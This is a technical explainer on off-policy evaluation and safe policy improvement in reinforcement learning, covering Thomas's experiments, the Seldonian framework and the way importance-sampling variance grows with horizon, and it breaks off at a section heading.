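These numbers are only rough thresholds. The main mountain-car experiment tested four data sizes (50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories), with 100 trials for each, so the exact version might have improved the policy with fewer than 900. An improvement in the average also doesn't mean that every trial found a better policy. Thomas reports that all trials returned a new policy at 5,000 trajectories, where all the methods reached an optimal policy. With 50 trajectories, the exact version never changed the policy.

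Cross-validation mattered most for the exact bounds. In the gridworld with 700 trajectories, it greatly improved their results. It slightly worsened the bootstrap's results because it sometimes kept the search too close to the old policy when overfitting was no longer a problem.

The advertising results are harder to interpret because the dissertation's text doesn't match its plot. According to the text, the approximate version improved the policy with as few as 1,000 users, and both versions could do so reliably with a few thousand. But the plot covers 10,000 to 100,000 users and averages only ten trials per setting. The text may describe an earlier experiment from the conference paper, whose advertising plot runs from 0 to 3,000 users and is for a version that improves the policy repeatedly.

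A rough calculation suggests that finding a safe improvement with 1,000 users would be hard. The dissertation's plot covers click-through rates from 0.27% to 0.38%. If clicks on different visits are independent, a t-test would need about 800 users who had seen the new policy to show that 0.38% is better than 0.27%. With 1,000 users in total, the test set contains 800, but they saw the old policy. A larger improvement would be easier to detect, so 1,000 is possible, but 10,000 has better support.

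### How easy the test problems were

The advertising improvement experiment apparently started from a weaker policy than the experiment in the previous section, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the previous section, Thomas used 100,000 users to show that a new policy was better than an already reasonable one, and the new policy was only about 15% better. In the improvement experiment, the plotted range starts at the click-through rate of a coin flip, so the policy to beat was apparently a coin flip, and a rise to 0.38% would be an improvement of about 40%. Coin-flip data also contain both actions in every state, and with two actions and ten visits, no importance weight can exceed 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024.

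Thomas simplified the gridworld from the evaluation experiments because even well-tuned algorithms with no safety guarantee needed an unexpectedly large number of trajectories to learn the original. In the simplified version, every move carries the same penalty, and the hand-tuned starting policy almost always reaches the goal within ten moves. Its return is 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. That room matters because the data needed to detect an improvement are roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size. All else equal, an improvement of 0.05 would take a hundred times as much data as one of 0.5.

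In mountain car, Thomas held every action fixed for 20 time steps to shorten the trajectories, because some of the inequalities he was comparing caused numerical overflows. This also made the statistical problem much easier. An optimal policy reaches the top after 5 decisions instead of 100. If the old policy chose among the three actions at random, the weight of a trajectory could be at most 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, with 5 decisions, compared with about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> with 100.

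Mountain car episodes end when the car reaches the goal, so a good policy produces short episodes, and the trajectories that matter most for evaluating it are short too. Those trajectories were therefore shorter than the table's limit of 100 decisions suggests. Good policies also produce short episodes in the gridworld, where the shortest path takes six moves. In many medical problems, however, a successful treatment doesn't end the sequence of decisions any sooner.

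The experiments show that tens to hundreds of trajectories can be enough to improve on a weak policy when there are few actions and few decisions, but not whether the same amount would improve a policy that experts have already tuned.

### Repeating the procedure

*Daedalus* is a version of the algorithm that improves the policy repeatedly. In each round it runs the accepted policy that it estimates to be best, adds one fifth of the new trajectories to the training set and the rest to the test set, and searches for another improvement. When it accepts a new policy, it empties the test set.

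Data from a better policy help because they contain more of the actions that an even better policy would take. In mountain car, a single round with 200 trajectories and approximate bounds gave an average return of about 0.6. Collecting the same number of trajectories over several rounds gave an average between 0.7 and 0.86.

But the error allowance applies to each round separately. Over k rounds, the probability of accepting at least one policy below the minimum level can be as high as kδ. The conference paper gave this limit as 2δ, whatever the number of rounds. Thomas (2017) corrected it to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. The dissertation already gave kδ.

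The mountain-car runs collected 50 trajectories per round, up to 900 trajectories, or 18 rounds. At δ = 0.05, the limit on the probability of an error somewhere in a run is therefore 18 × 0.05, or 90%, not the 10% implied in the paper. If the rounds were independent, the limit would be 1 − 0.95<sup>18</sup>, or about 60%, but they share training data, and Thomas says that nobody has proved this tighter limit. Keeping the total at 5% would mean allowing each round an error probability of 0.28%, and each test would then need about 1.8 times as much data when the variance term dominates the CUT inequality.

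The minimum level also stayed at the first policy's performance throughout, so later rounds guarantee only that a new policy is no worse than the original. A policy worse than the one just before it could pass the test, and the algorithm would rely on an ordinary estimate, with no guarantee, to avoid running it. A user can raise the minimum level after each success, but that makes each further improvement harder to prove.

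All published results for repeated improvement come from a variant called *Daedalus2*, which never empties its test set. This gives later tests much more data, but it weakens the proof. Early test results determine which policy runs next, and that policy produces training data used to choose the next candidate. The candidate therefore depends on the old test data, which the algorithm uses again to test it. Daedalus2 also uses its test data to estimate which policy is best. Even with exact bounds, Thomas claims a strict guarantee only up to the first change of policy. He expects the resulting bias to be small compared with how conservative the exact bounds are, which is plausible but unproven.

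The measured error rates were low. In the gridworld and advertising runs, Daedalus2 never accepted a policy worse than the original. In mountain car, the error rate was below 0.6% for every type of bound, compared with the 5% allowed. But the advertising result comes from only ten runs, and even if each run had a 25% chance of containing an error, all ten would be error-free about 6% of the time. The low rates also depend on how easy the problems were. An error can occur only if the search proposes a policy worse than the original, which is probably rare when the original is easy to beat. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often a bootstrap bound would wrongly accept a policy that is slightly worse.

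Repeated improvement also depends more on the assumption that the process stays the same. The conference paper notes that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day because users' behavior changes. In the dissertation's advertising runs, each round used data from 25,000 users, about a week's worth for a small company, so by the fourth round some of the test data would have been weeks old.

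### Limiting harm: the Seldonian framework

A policy can raise the average return and still do more of something the user wants to avoid. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the search-and-test method to cover this. They called their framework *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of harm, and the algorithm may return a new policy π only if it passes a test of

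$$g(\pi)=E[\text{harm}\mid\pi]-E[\text{harm}\mid\pi_0]\le 0 .$$

The probability of returning a policy that violates this condition must be at most δ. The 2015 method is the special case in which the only harm is a lower return. The framework also covers prediction tasks and allows several conditions at once, each with its own δ.

Their main example for sequential decisions is a simulated study of type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a patient injects

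$$\text{insulin}=\frac{\text{blood glucose}-\text{target}}{CF}+\frac{\text{carbohydrates in the meal}}{CR}.$$

The two constants, CF and CR, have to fit the individual patient. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar too high, while too much can make it dangerously low. The algorithm is designed to keep blood sugar near its target, on the condition that low blood sugar does not become more common. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal trials.

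One trajectory is one day. The data came from choosing CR and CF at random each day from a range that a physician would set. The algorithm considered 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original one. With one to five months of data from a single simulated patient, it could improve on the original range at δ = 0.05. In 200 trials, it never made low blood sugar more prevalent. A comparison algorithm without the safety test often did, even though its objective also penalized low blood sugar.

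One to five months is a realistic amount of data for one patient, but the statistical problem was unusually easy. Each trajectory had only one decision, the choice of CR and CF for that day. The importance weights were also small. Each candidate range covers a quarter of the original, so a day's weight is 4 if it falls inside the range and 0 otherwise. However, only about a quarter of the days, or 7 to 8 per month, provide information about a given candidate.

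Thomas and colleagues also chose the physician's range after simulating many settings, and it contained nearly optimal ones. A real physician would not have those simulation results. Their algorithm used a second, imperfect simulator to reduce the variance of its estimates, but they report only slightly weaker results without it. The bounds were approximate, and a true error rate of up to about 1.5% could plausibly produce 200 trials without an error. They later repeated the study on all ten of the simulator's adult patients. They present the work as a proof of principle that nobody should use directly in clinical practice.

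A later reimplementation shows how much depends on the choice of candidates. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial for an open-source software package, uses a different diabetes simulator and 2,500 simulated days, or almost seven years for one patient. At first, the algorithm could choose a range of any size, and it shrank the range until only a few days that happened to go well remained. Penalizing small ranges did not fully solve the problem, so the developers fixed the size at one third of the original area, which limits the weight to 3. They also picked a patient whose blood sugar was relatively stable, because many simulated patients reached physically impossible levels within hours.

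*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the method to training language models, with a t-test as the safety check. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) objects that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate a policy that somebody else has trained. The safety test does work for any policy chosen without the test data, but it can only accept or reject that policy, not make it safer.

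### Testing several candidates at once

Thomas left open whether it is better to test k candidates and allow each an error of δ/k, so that the total stays at δ. The CUT inequality gives a rough estimate of the extra data this would take. When its variance term dominates, the data needed grow in proportion to ln(2k/δ). At 95% confidence, testing two candidates takes about 19% more data than testing one, testing three takes 30% more, and testing a hundred takes 125% more. Setting aside a fifth of the data for the search, as Thomas does, raises the total by 25%. His split therefore needs about as much data as testing two or three candidates, but the search can consider any number of policies. Testing several makes more sense when the user already has a short list, or when the search can't reliably predict which candidate will pass.

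*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) is one of several recent papers that use this approach. It tests policies for choosing clinical actions by checking the rate of harmful actions, both overall and within groups of severe cases, and divides the error allowance equally among the tests. For example, ten policies each tested overall and in four groups make 50 tests, so a total allowance of 5% leaves 0.1% for each. The user can then choose any policy that passes, but adding candidates after seeing which ones failed requires a new argument that the guarantee still holds.

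*Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) proves the general principle that if lower bounds on every candidate's improvement over the old policy hold simultaneously with probability 1 − α, the user can use any method to choose among the candidates that pass, even one that looks at the same data. If none passes, the user keeps the old policy.

*StepCOPS* (2026), a method for choosing among language-model policies, certifies a floor under the 10th percentile of returns instead of the average. It bases this floor on a low-ranking value in the sample, and the paper treats the result as useful if that value is roughly at the 5th percentile or higher. Meeting that standard takes 248 trajectories for 20 candidates, 344 for 100 and 427 for 500, so 25 times as many candidates need only 1.7 times as much data.

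But even the smallest of these figures is well above the 50 trajectories in Thomas's best results, and the paper concludes that tens of trajectories are not enough for a useful guarantee of this kind. The trajectories must also be independent, so researchers using hospital records would have to count independent patients. If they have too few, they can consider fewer candidate policies, accept a lower confidence level, or decline to certify any policy.

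## Why does the data requirement grow with trajectory length and policy difference?

The 2015 experiments that needed only tens or hundreds of trajectories all had few actions and few decisions. How fast the data requirement rises outside those conditions depends mainly on the average squared importance weight. Both exceptions that Thomas named, very different policies and very long trajectories, increase this average.

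### The average squared weight

Suppose the behavior policy picks each of two actions with probability 0.5 at every step, while the evaluation policy picks the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Taking the first action multiplies the importance weight by 1.8, and taking the second multiplies it by 0.2. These factors average 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, so the average weight stays at 1 for any trajectory length. But the squares of the factors average 0.5 × 3.24 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 1.64.

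For any two policies, the average squared ratio in a state s is

$$\sum_a \pi_b(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\right)^2=\sum_a\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)^2}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}=1+\chi^2(s),\qquad \chi^2(s)=\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi_e(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_b(a\mid s)} .$$

The quantity χ² is the *chi-square divergence* between the policies in that state. It is zero if the two policies are identical there and 0.64 in the example.

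To get the average for a whole trajectory, start with the last step. Given everything that happened before it, the last squared ratio averages 1 + χ², so it contributes that factor. The same argument applies to the step before it, and so on back to the first. If χ² is the same in every state, the result is

$$E[w^2]=(1+\chi^2)^L ,$$

and the variance of the weight is this number minus 1. If χ² varies between states, its largest and smallest values give an upper and a lower limit. The table shows how the average squared weight grows for three evaluation policies, all with coin-flip data.

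| Evaluation policy's probability of the first action | Factor per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 141 | 19,800 | 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 50 |
| 0.54 | 1.0064 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.9 |

The *effective sample size* is the number of trajectories from the evaluation policy itself that would be about as informative as the weighted data. The usual approximation divides the number of recorded trajectories by the average squared weight:

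$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{E[w^2]} .$$

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps have an effective sample size of about 5. With 0.6 and 0.4, 100,000 trajectories of 100 steps still have an effective sample size of about 2,000. These figures are rough because the approximation ignores any connection between weights and returns.

The number of decisions a trajectory can contain before evaluation becomes unreliable depends on how much the two policies differ. Suppose a company has 100,000 trajectories from an old policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability, and wants them to be as informative as at least 100 trajectories collected under the new policy. The average squared importance weight can then be at most 1,000. That allows 13 decisions per trajectory if the new policy picks the first action with probability 0.9, 176 if the probability is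 0.6, and more than 1,000 if it is 0.54.

### Where the information goes

In 20 steps, the 0.9 policy picks the first action at least 18 times in about two thirds of trajectories. A policy that chooses by coin flip does so in about one trajectory in 5,000. So about 20 of the 100,000 recorded trajectories account for two thirds of the total weight, while a typical trajectory has a weight of about 0.00004.

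*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves a general version of this. Several earlier proofs of exponential growth relied on specially constructed problems. The paper assumes that the states and actions under the behavior policy settle into a stable long-run pattern. If the policies differ, the weight of almost every trajectory then shrinks exponentially with its length. In the example, it shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per step. The average weight stays at 1 only because a few trajectories have enormous weights. The paper also proves that, if the ratios are neither arbitrarily large nor arbitrarily close to zero, the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows at least exponentially once the horizon is long enough, unless the expected return shrinks toward zero.

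This concentration also makes the effective sample size hard to measure. Analysts usually estimate it from the recorded weights as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. In the 20-step example, nearly 80% of the average squared weight comes from the single sequence that takes the first action all 20 times, which has a probability of about one in a million under coin flips. A data set of 100,000 trajectories has a more than 90% chance of missing that sequence, and the formula then typically gives an effective sample size of around 20 instead of 5. Effective sample sizes reported for medical records can be too high for the same reason.

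### How far a policy can move

A new policy doesn't have to go all the way from 0.5 to 0.9. The previous section described mixtures of the old policy and a new one, and if the mixture moves a fraction α of the way, its chi-square divergence from the old policy is α² times as large. In the example, the average squared weight becomes

$$(1+0.64\,\alpha^2)^L\approx e^{\,0.64\,\alpha^2L} .$$

The average squared weight depends on α²L, so keeping it constant as the horizon L grows requires α to shrink in proportion to 1/√L. To keep it at or below 10, α can be at most 0.64 with 10 steps, 0.19 with 100 and 0.06 with 1,000. With α = 0.1 and 100 steps, the average squared weight is 1.9.

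This square-root rule helps explain why a safe improvement can be feasible when evaluating the full change is not. Suppose the gain from a mixture is proportional to α. Since the data needed to detect a gain grow with the inverse square of its size, the number of trajectories needed is proportional to $e^{0.64\alpha^2L}/\alpha^2$. This number is smallest at α = 1.25/√L, where it grows only in proportion to L. With 100 steps, the best α is 0.125. By this rough calculation, detecting the mixture's smaller gain from the old data takes about 170 times as many trajectories as detecting the full gain by running the new policy, while evaluating the full change from the old data takes about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> times as many as running the new policy.

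However, each round would then achieve only an eighth of the improvement. Covering the whole distance would take at least eight rounds, with new data from each accepted policy and an error allowance for every round.

The assumption of proportional gains also fails when a reward depends on a long series of correct actions, because a small step toward a good policy can then be almost worthless. Suppose the only reward comes after choosing the first action 20 times in a row. The coin-flip policy earns it about once in a million trajectories, and the 0.9 policy about once in eight. The best mixture by the formula above has α = 0.28 and earns the reward about once in 18,500 trajectories.

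### What per-decision and weighted estimators save

With per-decision weights, later ratios do not affect a reward's weight, so a reward at step 3 of the example has an average squared weight of 4.4 even if the trajectory lasts 20 steps.

To see how much this helps, suppose that each of the L steps gives a reward of 1/L whatever the action, so that every policy has a return of 1. The average square of a trajectory's estimate falls from 19,800 to about 520 with 20 steps, and from 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> with 100. This reduction factor grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, but the average square still grows exponentially because the last few rewards carry almost the full weight.

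If the only reward comes at the end, per-decision weighting does not reduce the variance. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions at each of H steps and earns 1 if every choice is correct, and 0 otherwise. The evaluation policy always takes the correct action, and the data come from a policy that picks each action with equal probability. The variance of the per-decision estimate from n trajectories is then $(2^H-1)/n$.

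On the same problem, weighted importance sampling instead gives an estimate of 0 until the rewarded sequence appears in the data, and exactly 1 from then on. The average error is therefore the probability that the sequence has not appeared in $n$ trajectories, $(1-2^{-H})^n$. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2,400 trajectories when $H$ is 10 and 2.4 million when $H$ is 20. Until the sequence appears, the estimate looks stable, because every resampled data set in a bootstrap would also give 0.

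But weighted importance sampling can be very accurate when all the trajectories with substantial weights have similar returns. In the problem where every step has a reward of 1/L, it gives the right answer from a single trajectory. It removes the variation caused by the total weight being too high or too low, but it cannot make up for trajectories missing from the data.

Liu and colleagues show when per-decision weighting removes the exponential growth. The main case involves *discounting*, which multiplies a reward's value by a fixed factor for each step of delay. If this factor times the largest possible ratio is at most 1, the variance grows no faster than the square of the horizon. In the example, the largest ratio is 1.8, so the discount factor could be at most 0.56, and a reward ten steps later would count for 0.3% of an immediate one. Another bound in the paper implies that a factor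 of 0.78 is low enough, but the same reward would still count for only 8%. The condition therefore holds mostly in problems where rewards late in a long trajectory hardly matter. With little discounting and a steady average reward, the variance still grows exponentially.

Per-decision weighting can even increase the variance. In one of the paper's two-step examples, the variance is 0.12 with ordinary importance sampling and 0.24 with the per-decision version. Per-decision weighting cannot increase the variance if trajectories with larger weights also tend to have larger weighted rewards. The paper suggests that this condition may hold when the evaluation policy is close to optimal.

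*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2022) reports a simulation in which per-decision importance sampling had a much larger error than ordinary importance sampling. The agent moves along a line, receives a reward of −1 for each step before the last, and then receives a final reward that depends on which end it reaches. In the largest version of the task, with 1,000 trajectories, the mean squared error was 0.30 for ordinary importance sampling and 15.2 for the per-decision version, although the evaluation policy was near-optimal. This is probably because the final reward and the step penalties almost cancel, and weighting them separately destroys the cancellation.

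### A limit for every unbiased estimator

In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) prove a limit on how much an estimator without these enormous weights could help in the hardest case, where the analyst does not assume that situations ever recur. The state is then the entire history of observations and actions. *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (2019) calls these problems tree-structured, because each state occurs at only one time step and only one trajectory leads to it.

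Let $w_t$ be the product of the first t ratios and $V(s_t)$ the evaluation policy's expected return from state $s_t$ onward. For discrete observations and actions, with the whole reward arriving at the end, the variance of any unbiased estimate from one trajectory is at least

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L+1}E\big[\,w_{t-1}^2\;\mathrm{Var}_t\big(V(s_t)\big)\big] ,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_t$ measures how much the next chance event changes the expected return, given the history so far. With n trajectories, one divides by n. The formula multiplies the effect of each chance event by the squared weight that has accumulated before it.

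Suppose that a treatment involves 20 decisions and then succeeds or fails with equal probability, whatever the decisions were, but the analyst does not know that the decisions are irrelevant. Twenty-five patients treated under the evaluation policy would be enough to estimate the success rate with a standard error of 0.1. With coin-flip data and the 0.9 policy, any unbiased estimator would need about 495,000 patients for the same precision. Without more knowledge of the problem, no unbiased method can avoid this exponential growth, whether or not it uses importance sampling.

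The bound does not cover biased estimators such as weighted importance sampling. It is also zero when the environment is deterministic, as in the problem by Guo and colleagues, even though ordinary importance sampling has a variance of about $2^H$ there. That variance comes from the behavior policy's random choice of actions, and accurate predictions of what each action leads to would remove it.

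Jiang and Li's *doubly robust* estimator uses such predictions. Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the predicted return after taking action a in state s, and $\hat V(s)$ the average of these predictions under the evaluation policy. Working backward from the end of the trajectory, the estimator computes

$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio at step t and $D_{L+1}=0$. Only the difference between the prediction and what actually happened gets multiplied by the weight. If the predictions come from separate data, the estimate is unbiased even when they are wrong. If they are perfect, its variance equals the bound.

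Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust estimator on mountain car, with up to 100 decisions per trajectory and 5,000 trajectories from a random policy. With a suitable split of the data between prediction and estimation, it was more accurate for all four evaluation policies than both per-decision and weighted importance sampling using all the data. Mountain car suited the method because only the starting position is random, so a good prediction can remove most of the variance.

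They also used the method to choose new policies in mountain car, with approximate confidence bounds. It achieved much larger improvements than importance sampling, which could not accept policies very different from the old one. When they deliberately proposed bad policies, the method was about as safe as importance sampling at 5,000 trajectories.

*From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* proves the same kind of bound for learning. It applies to estimates of the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy would most increase its return.

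The bound is lower if different histories can lead to the same state. Its formula then replaces the accumulated weight with the ratio of how often the evaluation policy reaches that state and action to how often the behavior policy does. Estimators that weight states instead of trajectories are based on this ratio. The other remedies keep the trajectory weight but aim to reduce the number of factors in it.

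### Fewer, longer-lasting decisions

Guo and colleagues reduce the number of ratios in the weight by having both policies choose among *options*, small policies that run for several steps before the next choice. If both policies use the same options and each option lasts at least J steps, the weight contains at most H/J ratios. In the running example, five choices among four-step options would lower the average squared weight from 19,800 to 12, provided each policy chooses between options with the same probabilities it used for actions.

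One test of this used a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid. The taxi observed both its own position and the passenger's imprecisely. The behavior policy chose a random option with probability 0.3, and the evaluation policy did so with probability 0.05. Options lasting two or three steps reduced the mean squared error about tenfold compared with single-step decisions. For an unbiased estimator, that is equivalent to having about ten times as much data.

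The method requires that the old policy already chose whole options. If it chose each action separately, grouping the actions afterwards leaves the weights unchanged. The new policy must also finish each option it starts, a restriction Thomas accepted in his shortened version of mountain car.

Options also help when only a small part of a policy changes. If the new policy alters one three-step option that occurs once in each trajectory, the weight contains only three ratios, however long the trajectory is. A hospital revising one short stage of a long treatment could benefit from this, as long as the rest of its protocol stays the same.

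The data requirement can also shrink if both policies reach some point in the trajectory with the same distribution of states. In the taxi problem, the passenger waits at one of four places at random, so the taxi's position at pickup has the same distribution under both policies. Guo and colleagues could therefore estimate the rewards before and after the pickup separately, without applying the earlier weights to the later rewards. This also reduced the error about tenfold, with ordinary single-step policies. In the running example, it would be like replacing a 20-step trajectory, whose average squared weight is 19,800, with two 10-step trajectories at 141 each.

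### Leaving out part of the weight

Starting a new weight at the pickup is a special case of a more general method. Split the weight for a reward r into two factors, $W_1$ and $W_2$, so that $W_1$ has an average of 1. Then

$$E[W_1W_2\,r]=E[W_2\,r]+\mathrm{Cov}(W_1,\,W_2\,r) .$$

Leaving out $W_1$ therefore introduces a bias equal to the covariance. If the decisions behind $W_1$ have no effect on the later reward, the covariance is zero, and leaving out $W_1$ lowers the variance without introducing bias.

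*Incremental importance sampling*, also from Guo and colleagues, keeps only the most recent k ratios for each reward, where k is set to minimize the sum of the squared bias and the variance, both estimated from the data. They tested it on a problem with 50 short episodes in a row, each with two decisions and a slight effect on later episodes. Its mean squared error was about a tenth that of the other estimators they tried, including weighted importance sampling, and at some data sizes about a hundredth that of the unweighted estimators.

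This problem was designed to resemble diabetes treatment and advertising. In both, researchers often treat each day or visit as a separate trajectory, as the Seldonian diabetes study did, although morning blood sugar depends on the evening before. Doing this with real patients would mean dropping part of the importance weight without checking the covariance.

The check can fail if the sample has missed the rare trajectories with large weights, because the estimated covariance can then be close to zero when the true one is large. The method's estimate converges to the correct value as the data grows, but it may be biased with finite data, so the exact bounds from earlier sections no longer apply.

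Bossens and Thomas choose which importance ratios to drop by state instead of by time step. They fit a model to the data and drop the ratios from every state where the predicted return is nearly the same for all actions. The upper bound on the variance then grows exponentially with the number of decisions made in the remaining states, rather than with trajectory length. In the task where an agent moves along a line, actions have no effect in most positions. Dropping the ratios from those positions reduced the error of ordinary importance sampling from 0.30 to 0.003 in the largest version of the task.

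In three other simulated problems, the savings depended on whether such states existed. The table shows the mean squared error of weighted importance sampling in each problem. The scales differ between problems, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Problem | All states weighted | Unimportant states dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Line with random movements, largest version | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Inventory management, 100 trajectories | 0.049 | 0.009 |
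| Inventory management, 1,000 trajectories | 0.082 | 0.012 |
| Taxi, horizon about 10 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Taxi, horizon about 50 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Taxi, horizon about 250 | 441 | 473 |
| Taxi, horizon about 1,000 | 8,234 | 7,949 |

In inventory management, the size of an order hardly matters when the store is nearly full, but in the taxi problem most moves matter. Dropping states made almost no difference in the taxi problem at long horizons, while an estimator that weights states had an error of only about 232 at a horizon of about 1,000. The paper says its method consistently improves accuracy, but its results include several exceptions besides these.

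This approach also assumes that the fitted model correctly identifies which actions are unimportant. Wrongly dropping a state introduces a bias that more data will not remove unless the model improves.

### Choosing the policy that collects the data

If the data have not been collected yet, one can also choose a behavior policy that makes the estimate more accurate. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) shows that a well-chosen behavior policy can give an unbiased estimate with a lower mean squared error than running the evaluation policy itself. This is possible because the variance depends on the product of each trajectory's weight and return, so unequal weights can reduce it when they offset differences in the returns. The approximate effective sample size does not reflect this advantage because it never exceeds the number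 of recorded trajectories.

For example, suppose the evaluation policy produces a return of 1 in one trajectory out of 100 and 0 in the rest. Its returns have a variance of 0.0099. If a behavior policy produces the successful trajectories half the time, each success has an importance weight of 0.02, and the variance of the weighted returns is 0.0001. Estimating the evaluation policy's average return to a given accuracy then takes about a hundredth as much data from the behavior policy as from the evaluation policy itself.

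The best behavior policy depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance, so Hanna and colleagues search for a good one while collecting data, and their experiments confirm that this lowers the error. But someone has to be willing to run the policies that the search proposes, which is a problem when the rare outcome is a medical complication, because the most informative policy for measuring its frequency is one that causes it often.

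## Does using the state remove the exponential growth?

Weighting whole trajectories treats every history as unique, which wastes data if the recorded state contains everything that matters for the future. In that case, two patients who reach the same state by different routes have the same prospects, so an analyst can pool their records from that point on. Methods that pool records this way can remove the exponential growth, but only if the data cover the states that the evaluation policy visits. If the recorded state leaves out something important, these methods can converge to a wrong answer.

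### What pooling saves

Per-decision importance sampling multiplies the reward at step t by the ratios of all the steps up to t. Write $w_{t-1}$ for the product of the ratios before step t, $\rho_t$ for the ratio at step t, and $d_t^e(s)$ and $d_t^b(s)$ for the probabilities that the evaluation and behavior policies are in state s at step t. Averaging the earlier weight over all the histories that lead to s gives

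$$E[w_{t-1}\mid s_t=s]=\frac{d_t^e(s)}{d_t^b(s)} .$$

This holds because each history's weight times its probability under the behavior policy equals its probability under the evaluation policy, and these probabilities add up to $d_t^e(s)$. If the state contains everything that matters, the earlier history tells us nothing more about the reward, so this ratio can replace the product:

$$V(\pi_e)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}E\left[\frac{d_t^e(s_t)}{d_t^b(s_t)}\,\rho_t\,r_t\right].$$

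Suppose there is only one state, and at each of L steps the first action earns 1/L and the second earns nothing. As in the previous section, the data come from coin flips, and the evaluation policy picks the first action with probability 0.9, so its expected return is 0.9. The state ratio is always 1, so the weight on each reward is just the action ratio for its own step. The average squared weight is 1.64 for every reward, compared with 1.64<sup>t</sup> for the reward at step t with per-decision weights, or 1.64<sup>L</sup> with whole-trajectory weights.

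The table shows roughly how many trajectories each method needs for a standard error of 0.05.

| Method | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory weights | 55,000 | 7.7 million | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Per-decision weights | 4,900 | 190,000 | 10<sup>21</sup> |
| State weights | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| Running the evaluation policy | 4 | 2 | 1 |

With state weights, longer trajectories even help here, because each one contains more records of the same state.

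The saving can be just as large when there are many states. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that moves around a circle of states. The old policy usually moves clockwise, and the new one moves counterclockwise just as often. In the long run, both policies spend the same share of time in each state, so the state ratios are again 1. If each policy moves in its preferred direction with probability 0.9, the average squared weight is 8.1 for one step but more than a billion for a ten-step trajectory.

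But the state ratio can also grow exponentially. In the problem by Guo and colleagues from the previous section, an agent earns a reward only if it makes the correct choice at every step, so the state has to record whether all choices so far were correct. With 20 steps, the evaluation policy always reaches the last decision with every earlier choice correct, but a policy that flips a coin at each step does so in only one of 524,288 trajectories on average. Pooling doesn't help because almost no trajectories pass through the later states that the evaluation policy visits.

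### Learned models and fitted Q-evaluation

The most direct way to pool data is to learn a model of the environment. With a finite number of states and actions, one can count how often each action in each state led to each next state:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)} .$$

The average reward after each action, $\hat r(s,a)$, completes the model. Starting from the observed distribution of first states, one then calculates where the evaluation policy would go and what it would earn:

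$$\hat d_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}\hat d_t(s)\,\pi_e(a\mid s)\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \hat V=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{s,a}\hat d_t(s)\,\pi_e(a\mid s)\,\hat r(s,a).$$

The behavior policy's action probabilities do not appear in these formulas, so a hospital could use them without knowing how likely its doctors were to choose each treatment. The model can also evaluate a sequence of actions that never occurs in the data, as long as each of its steps occurs in some trajectory.

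*Fitted Q-evaluation* skips the model and predicts returns directly. The *Q-function*, $Q_t(s,a)$, is the expected total reward from step t onward after taking action a in state s and then following the evaluation policy. The method works backward:

1. At the last step, fit a function that predicts the reward from the state and action.
2. At the step before, fit a function that predicts the reward plus the value of the next state, using the function from the last step to calculate that value.
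3. Repeat until the first step, then average the predictions over the starting states and the evaluation policy's actions.

If the environment behaves the same way at every step, each fit can use all the recorded transitions $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s_i')$, and step 2 solves

$$\hat Q_t=\arg\min_f\sum_i\Big(f(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s_i')\,\hat Q_{t+1}(s_i',a)\Big)^2 .$$

This is ordinary regression, so it also works when there are too many states to count. Duan and Wang (2020) prove in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* that when each fitted function is a weighted sum of d known features, fitted Q-evaluation gives the same estimate as a model learned with those features. The estimate can also be written as a weighted average of the recorded rewards, which makes it a form of importance sampling.

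### Weighting state visits

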